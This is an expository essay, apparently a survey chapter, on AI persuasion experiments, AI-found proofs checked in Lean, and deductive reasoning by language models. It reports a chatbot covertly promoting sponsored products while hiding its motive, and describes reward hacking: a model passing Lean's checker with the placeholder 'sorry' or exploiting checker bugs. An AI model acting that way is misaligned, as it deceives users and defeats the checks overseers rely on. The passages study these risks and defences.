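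Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply similar reasoning to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They accept that AI makes misleading content cheaper, more polished and easier to personalise. But they argue that people already had access to far more of it than they could read, and that those who read the most tend to seek it out because they already agree with it. Voters are also influenced by party loyalties, friends and other sources of news. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

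One reply is that reaching people who already agree is still useful. A campaign can win by getting its supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind.

A more serious reply is that people now seek out the persuader. Salvi and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. A company that controls such an assistant doesn't need to buy users' attention. Simon and Altay's argument about an oversupply of content doesn't apply well here, because the assistant chooses which content the user sees.

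But controlling the assistant isn't enough to persuade people. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had users' attention for eight weeks and still hardly changed their views on basic income. The shoppers had asked for a recommendation and probably had no strong feelings about unfamiliar books, while Velez's users had come for help with other things. An assistant may therefore have the most influence on choices that people hand over to it. How much that matters for politics depends on how many voters ask an AI whom to vote for.

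Persuaders also have to keep people's attention, since most of the effect of one conversation disappears within a year. Political opponents can use the same models, and if both sides reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, much of their influence should cancel out, as it does with advertisements. This protection is weaker when a person relies on a single company's assistant.

### Labels

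Labeling a message as AI-written could limit its persuasive effect by putting people on their guard. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although most people believed them.

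Labels might limit persuasion more if they disclose a message's motive rather than its author. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a promoted product, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The drop could be due to chance, but given the margins of error, the true reduction could also be as large as about 12 points. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a promoted product.

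Only 14.6% of people who talked to the chatbot that hid its motive noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% for the openly enthusiastic one, but far fewer people chose a sponsored book with the secretive chatbot. At least with these models, a seller who wants to avoid detection has to give up some persuasive power.

### Convincing almost anyone of anything

People sometimes use "superhuman persuasion" to mean the power to convince almost anyone of almost anything, which would require overcoming firm opposition in nearly every listener. An AI could be more persuasive than every human and still fall far short of that, just as the world's best salesperson fails to sell to most people.

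Current effects are much smaller than that. The most persuasive conversations in the levers study moved people by only about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Almost four in ten shoppers ignored the persuasive chatbot's sponsored books, although the choice was free and they had little reason to resist.

Averages alone can't settle the question, because a 16-point average shift could come from a few people changing their minds completely while most didn't move. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to recruit people with firm views or a lot to lose, and count how many changed sides and didn't change back. The work on conspiracy theories comes closest, since its participants believed the theories they discussed. Committed believers can evidently be moved, but GPT-4 reduced their belief by only about a fifth on average.

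A much longer campaign by a trusted AI might have a larger effect. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested usually argued only in passing, and nobody has yet measured the effect of eight weeks of persistent argument.

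## Deductive reasoning that a computer can check

A program can check whether a proof is valid, though not whether an argument will persuade someone. Developers can use such checks to train models, which is partly why language models helped in 2026 to settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, and in one case for 167 years.

### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning on mathematics repeats a short loop:

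1. The developer gives the model a problem whose solution a program can check.
2. The model writes many attempts, each with its intermediate steps.
3. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely.
5. The developer moves on to other problems, choosing harder ones as the model improves.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, and the three that succeed all began by working out a few small cases. After the update, the model will try small cases slightly more often, on this problem and on similar ones, even though nobody showed it that trick. If all 64 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

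The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a known one, so it accepts right answers reached through bad reasoning. A proof assistant is stricter because it checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It also works on unsolved problems, provided that someone can state them in that language, so training can continue after human solutions run out.

The checker is just as useful after training. A model that proves a certain theorem once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of proving it within about 4,600 attempts, and the checker automatically rejects the failures.

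A model can learn to exploit any loophole in the checker. Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results below, accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for an unfinished proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it makes Lean treat any statement as proved, true or false. If a developer forgot to reject proofs containing "sorry", the model could earn full marks by writing only that word.

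### A theorem in two lines

Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The Lean website includes this short theorem:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line states that the factorial n! is greater than 0 for every natural number n. Earlier, the website defines 0! as 1 and (n + 1)! as (n + 1) × n!.

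The second line is the proof. The command `intro n` takes an arbitrary n, and `induction n` splits the problem into two cases. The first case is n = 0, and the second is to show that if the statement holds for some number, it also holds for the next one. The command `grind [factorial]` runs an automatic tool that finishes both cases using the definition of factorial. The first case comes down to 1 > 0, and the second to the fact that multiplying n! by n + 1 keeps it positive.

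Lean expands these commands into a full proof made of elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step obeys the rules of logic and that together they prove exactly the statement in the first line. The kernel applies the same checks whether a professor, a language model or `grind` found the steps. Changing `0 <` to `1 <` would make the statement false, because 0! is 1, and no commands on the second line could then produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

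But the kernel can't check that the definition matches what people mean by a factorial. If the website had mistakenly set 0! to 2, the theorem would be about a different function, though it would still be true and Lean would accept the same proof.

Hales reports that Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Anyone writing a new proof can cite these theorems without proving them again.

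### Long proofs

Checking matters more as proofs get longer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step proof without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model can retry it once, a step fails only when both tries are wrong, which happens once in 10,000 times (0.01²). The model then completes the proof 99% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰).

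| Length of proof | No checker | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% |

It helps to check steps as the model writes them. If the computer checked only finished proofs, the model would need about three attempts on average for a 100-step proof, but about 23,000 for a 1,000-step proof.

Retries help much less if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose half of its errors come from steps that it will get wrong however often it tries. One retry per step then raises the success rate on 100-step proofs from 37% to 60%, and unlimited retries would raise it to only 61%. To do better, the model would need to find a proof that avoids those steps.

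A checker also doesn't show whether a valid step is useful. Someone could deduce many true facts about prime numbers without getting closer to the theorem they wanted to prove. Checking can make a model's deductions reliable, but the model still has to find the useful ones among an enormous number of valid steps.

### Olympiad problems and known theorems

School competitions allow a direct comparison with people of known skill. A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, in 2024, according to a timeline on the Lean website. About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about the top quarter win gold or silver.

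People wrote the Olympiad problems and knew the solutions, but the AI system had to find its own. Its result put it in about the top quarter of contestants, who are highly selected. We can infer little from this result about AI in 2026, which can solve problems that had no known solution.

AI has clearly overtaken people at translating known proofs into Lean. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, writes that its formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

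The mathematical ideas in that project came from people. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model worked from a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. So the project showed that AI could follow a very long argument and fill in every omitted detail, but not that it could invent such an argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

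In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a written paper. Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

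No referee could have read that much, but the proof didn't need one. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They worked through four questions that Buzzard had set out the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement say what it should? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it, well before there was a proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit.
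- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

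The number theorist Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude could not have slipped in an extra assumption (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). One independent checker, written in a different programming language, checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

In the announcement, which Harrison Dupré quotes, Alpöge described discovering the proof "working with Claude". A mathematician working with an AI had therefore proved something that no mathematician had proved without one. This doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone, or whether someone less expert could have found the proof with Claude's help.

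The TechSpot article *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* described the proof as unreadable to humans. The proof is 34 times as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and mathematicians will want an explanation of why it works.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a better test of what a model can do without human guidance. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a quadrillion for 50 variables.

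Cleverer algorithms do better, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit. They hypothesized that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers then showed that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal model had refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

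2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The algorithm has no practical use in its current form. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). The observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The algorithm still refutes the hypothesis, because the hypothesis was about all input sizes. Szeider also found that the statement OpenAI had checked in Lean was a correct version of the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough for the refutation.

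The refutation does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Results that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes unusually clearly what Claude and people each contributed. Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October "with no human input", after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text), or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had posed the question and supplied 27 years of related research, but nobody worked with Claude on the discovery itself, whereas Alpöge had worked with it on the Riemann hypothesis.

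Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that gave up some of the speed to make the idea clearer. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation. The result may have been within human reach all along, and researchers who believed the hypothesis may have spent little time trying to refute it. However, the models found the first proof without knowing that one existed, which is much harder than simplifying a known proof.

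### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of how often a model fails than a few famous successes do. The release, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted.

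Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so the model did nearly everything after people chose the problems and wrote the prompts.

The 9% success rate is not comparable to an exam score because these were research problems. Free Press Journal reports that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, or six working years for one person. No one person could expect to make progress on 372 open problems in that time. The comparison overstates the model's ability if OpenAI picked problems that looked manageable, and an hour of its computing may cost much more than an hour of a mathematician's time.

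The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In January 2026, Bill Gasarch expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog he writes with Fortnow.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, none of which included Lean code. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains one reason such results are hard to formalise. A computer scientist can see at a glance that a combination of simple operations runs quickly, but proving this in Lean requires describing in detail how a machine would carry them out. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean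 proof of one of the results Fortnow had in mind, and Fortnow added that readers might ignore the whole post.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but people can still be mistaken about what it proves. Buzzard gives an example of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem but uses "natural numbers" where it should use "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

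Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would notice that mistake right away. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, any claim about all natural numbers smaller than 0 is true, because there are no such numbers. A model that proves such a claim hasn't cheated, but it hasn't done what its user wanted.

An expert can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes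 sense because an error in defining one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily think that the main result had been checked.

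Proof assistants can have bugs. Buzzard mentions one in Lean that affected its ability to reject false proofs. A model trained to get past the checker might find such a bug before people do, so it is safer to run several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

This gives little reason to doubt the two best-known results, because people examined both formal statements. It matters more for the hundreds of less famous theorems. When Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's release in November, nobody had done all the checks for many of them, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

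### Choosing questions and building theories

People posed every question described above. Riemann's hypothesis became important because it connects prime numbers with many other parts of mathematics, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis became important because it would have explained why so many problems seemed hard. People judged both questions worth asking without a proof that they were.

The training loop doesn't directly teach this kind of judgement, because no program can check whether a question is interesting. A developer could reward a model for definitions that shorten other proofs, or for conjectures that turn out to be true and hard to prove, though such conjectures can still be dull.

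Building a theory lies somewhere in between. A new concept may be the only practical way to reach a proof, and rewarding a model for proofs would then also reward it for inventing the concept. The Lean and Mathlib communities evidently think the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains "new ideas", since they expect mathematicians to explain them. Gasarch mocks the usual distinction between AI and mathematicians with an admitted joke that AI, unlike most mathematicians, merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly.

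Mathematicians also want to understand a result so that they can use it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among those who agreed to examine the refutation of their own hypothesis. AI may take over some of this work too. Gasarch found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, but Claude wrote a clearer account of the Unique Games proof when Fortnow asked for one.

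### Comparison with the best mathematicians

Mathematicians largely agree that AI has become very good at proofs. Seven experts on formal mathematics write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI is now "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without a proof assistant. They worry more about what people will do with this ability, and warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion".

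Alpöge saw in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both the loss of "a principal guiding light" and the hope of a new dawn across science. Gasarch expects that people will still read the AI's proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, and that this will take time.

Whether AI has surpassed the best mathematicians depends on which part of their work one compares. An AI that solves an open problem has outperformed everyone who tried it. Claude and OpenAI's model each did this by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI's model did it again by solving the Unique Games Conjecture. These results are stronger than an Olympiad medal because no human had solved either problem.

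These results don't show that AI would beat a leading mathematician on every problem. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten of the problems it attempted, and a specialist might solve some of those first. To measure how often that happens, researchers could give the same new problems to leading specialists, an AI, and specialists who use AI, with enough time for each.

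## Deductive reasoning in ordinary language

Most deductions are never checked with a proof assistant. For example, a tenant might read a lease to work out who has to pay for a broken boiler. A program could check the tenant's argument only after someone had decided exactly what every sentence in the lease meant, which is often the hardest part.

### Ambiguous and unstated premises

"You may have cake or fruit" seems to imply that you may have cake. In standard formal logic this doesn't follow, because the permission could cover only the fruit. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) collects inferences like this one, where textbook logic and everyday understanding disagree. A model has to work out whether the speaker intends the textbook reading or the everyday one.

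Speakers also leave premises out. "It's Sunday, so the shop is closed" is valid only if the shop closes every Sunday, which the speaker assumes the listener knows. A reasoner has to supply such premises without inventing ones the speaker would reject.

An argument can also look valid because its conclusion is true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

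- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

All three sentences are true, but the third doesn't follow from the other two. The first premise allows things other than flowers, such as grass and cows, to need water too, and the premises don't rule out that roses are among those other things. The mistake is obvious in another argument with the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. The rose argument would be valid if its second premise and conclusion were swapped, because if all flowers need water and roses are flowers, roses must need water.

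### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) report that people in a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues gave the same new syllogisms to people and several early language models, and both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

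Early models already did better than people on some syllogisms. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people who had each answered all 64 possible pairs of premises. On the 27 pairs that imply a conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. But the right answer for the other 37 pairs was "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave, so the best model would have scored only about 32% over all 64.

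By late 2025, the best models had almost no belief bias left. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when belief and logic agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The study tested no people, so the human results in the first row of the table come from *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, which gave participants six syllogisms.

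| Who answered | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pain study | 99% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |

Half of the 160 syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", which nobody has beliefs about. The models' gaps on ordinary sentences could therefore be about twice as large as those in the table, though the two Gemini models' gaps would still be very small.

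A model can reach the right verdict but explain it wrongly, and the error may go unnoticed unless someone checks the explanation. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 classic syllogisms in four formats. GPT-5 judged every syllogism correctly in only one format, which replaced the words with long strings of random symbols, and about a tenth of those correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. Written reasoning can also support a believable mistake. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoned step by step about an invalid syllogism and called it "a classic example of a valid deductive argument".

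### The card test

The Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, tests whether people know what would disprove a rule. Four cards show an odd number, an even number, a capital letter and a small letter. The rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

Only an odd number paired with a small letter would break the rule, so the answer is the odd number and the small letter. Most people choose the odd number and the capital, but the capital can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Fewer than 10% of people get the abstract version right, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). People do much better with a rule about conduct, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must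 wear gloves".

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared people with three chatbots on the same version of this task. In English, people answered 19.0% of the questions correctly, ChatGPT 84.9%, Claude 98.3% and Gemini 100%. In Russian, however, ChatGPT did worse than people.

The task appears in many textbooks, so the chatbots may have memorized the answer. Abe and colleagues wrote 160 new problems to test smaller, openly available models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all the problems about conduct and 70% of those with arbitrary rules. Memorizing the classic puzzle can't fully explain these results. The 30-point gap shows that a rule's content still affected the model's accuracy, even though it could evidently apply the logic. People also do better with rules about conduct than with arbitrary ones.

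### Reading more into a sentence than it says

Good formal logic can interfere with ordinary conversation. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 people and 25 models in four languages. In one question, they were told that the lawn had not been mowed and that Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." They were then asked whether it was true, based on what Mary said, that Paul got the money.

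People answered no to questions like this more than 88% of the time, because they took Mary to mean "only if". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered no 11% of the time, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also kept to the literal meaning. The models were right in strict logic, since Paul might have earned 50€ by washing the car. Morosi and colleagues scored the everyday reading as correct, so their results measure agreement with ordinary usage rather than skill at deduction.

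Other models read "only if" even into sentences like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer for 97% of sentences like Mary's, but for only 17% of sentences like the one about John. People gave the expected answer for sentences of this second kind just 57% of the time.

Training models to reason may have made them more literal. Ozeki and colleagues asked models whether "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". In textbook logic it does, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Reasoning models almost always answered yes, while some models without reasoning training more often gave the everyday answer, no. Even when told to use common sense, the two gpt-oss models gave the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one. The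 study had no human participants, so people trained in logic judged what the everyday answers were.

Models sometimes miss the literal reading when it is the right one. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

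Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people tested scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version, which suggests that it was giving the answer to the original. But none of the models could write out extended reasoning before answering, as people normally have them do for hard problems. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both kinds, so the weakness seems to be specific to particular models.

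### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models trained to reason fail completely once a problem gets large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
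- In Checker Jumping, two sets of checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, and that ordinary models often did better than reasoning ones on the easiest puzzles. The Apple researchers saw little improvement when they gave models the method for solving Hanoi.

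The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the models' failures to the test. A Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, the answer alone would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. The reply also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, several of the models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

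These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse itself. Nine disks take 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, which is well within the limit. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* rejects another explanation, that one random choice in a long list of moves ruins the answer. When the researchers removed the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed even earlier, at eight disks.

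*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reran two of the puzzles and found evidence for both sides. Models still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. But they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions, so the number of pairs was evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

Researchers still disagree about whether carrying out a known method is part of reasoning. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. A model that can write this as a program knows the method, although it could have copied the program from a textbook. Carrying out the method move by move requires keeping track of where every disk is. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle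 and then an illegal one. It continued for another 40 moves and reported that it had finished.

Later models have made the broad version of Apple's claim hard to defend. A system that can't keep a few hundred steps in order could not have written the millions of lines of checked proof that Claude produced in 2026. But Claude had a proof assistant to catch its errors. The proofs therefore don't show how many moves a 2026 model could write out correctly without help, though in practice a person would also write a program to solve a 15-disk puzzle.

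### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have proved limits that don't depend on any particular test. Almost all language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words in parallel, so producing each new piece of text takes the same number of sequential steps whether the problem is ten words long or ten thousand.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) states that a single pass can compute only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate is on when most of its inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and the number of layers stays constant as the input gets longer.

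*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that such circuits can multiply and sort. They probably can't follow a long series of changes in which each depends on the one before. For example, if someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, no fixed number of layers should be enough to work out the final order for a long enough list of swaps. This argument assumes that TC⁰ is weaker than a class called NC¹, which most experts believe but nobody had proved when these papers appeared.

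Writing out steps gets around the limit. If the model writes the new order of the cups after each swap, the next pass can read that order and make just one more swap. The text serves as memory, and the more the model writes, the more successive stages it can carry out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

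These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A syllogism has only two premises, so the theory allows a model to judge it in one pass, and belief bias must have another cause. The theory also does not predict the collapse at nine disks, since those models were already writing out their steps.

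Writing out the steps also helps models with short arguments. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested models on the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 normally write out their reasoning before answering. When this was switched off, their accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points, mostly on questions about logic.

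### Deduction in legal work

Lawyers often argue in syllogisms, with a rule as the first premise and the facts of the case as the second. The conclusion can be wrong because the lawyer chose the wrong rule, got a fact wrong, or made an error of deduction in applying the rule to the facts.

*DeonticBench* (2026) separates identifying the rule and the facts from drawing the conclusion by having models translate cases into Prolog, a programming language that carries out the deduction. On hard housing and immigration cases, most errors by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 came from choosing the wrong rule or misreading it. On tax cases, the models often recorded a fact incorrectly, such as whether someone was filing jointly. These wrong premises made the answers unreliable even though Prolog did the deduction.

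Models also make mistakes when they apply the rules themselves. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) tested four models on contracts with many nested conditions. In 71% of the errors, they attached a calculation to the wrong condition, for example by charging the "Tier A" rate for a "Tier B" shipment. The models almost never got the arithmetic wrong. Another model sorted these errors, so the percentage is approximate.

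Some of these mistakes are hard to spot because the answer sounds right. *LEGO* (2026) found that about 7% of wrong answers skipped an exception to a rule and about 8% merged distinct legal concepts, such as a presumption and a legal fiction. A presumption normally gives way to contrary evidence but a legal fiction does not, so confusing them changes the conclusions that follow. Factual errors can be just as hard to spot. In *LegalScope* (2026), which used real Chinese cases, some fluent answers relied on details missing from the case file.

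Models are better at resisting other people's factual errors than at pointing them out. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges and received the correct record and a lawyer's argument containing a planted error. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they openly corrected it just 9% of the time, or 25% when their instructions explicitly told them to.

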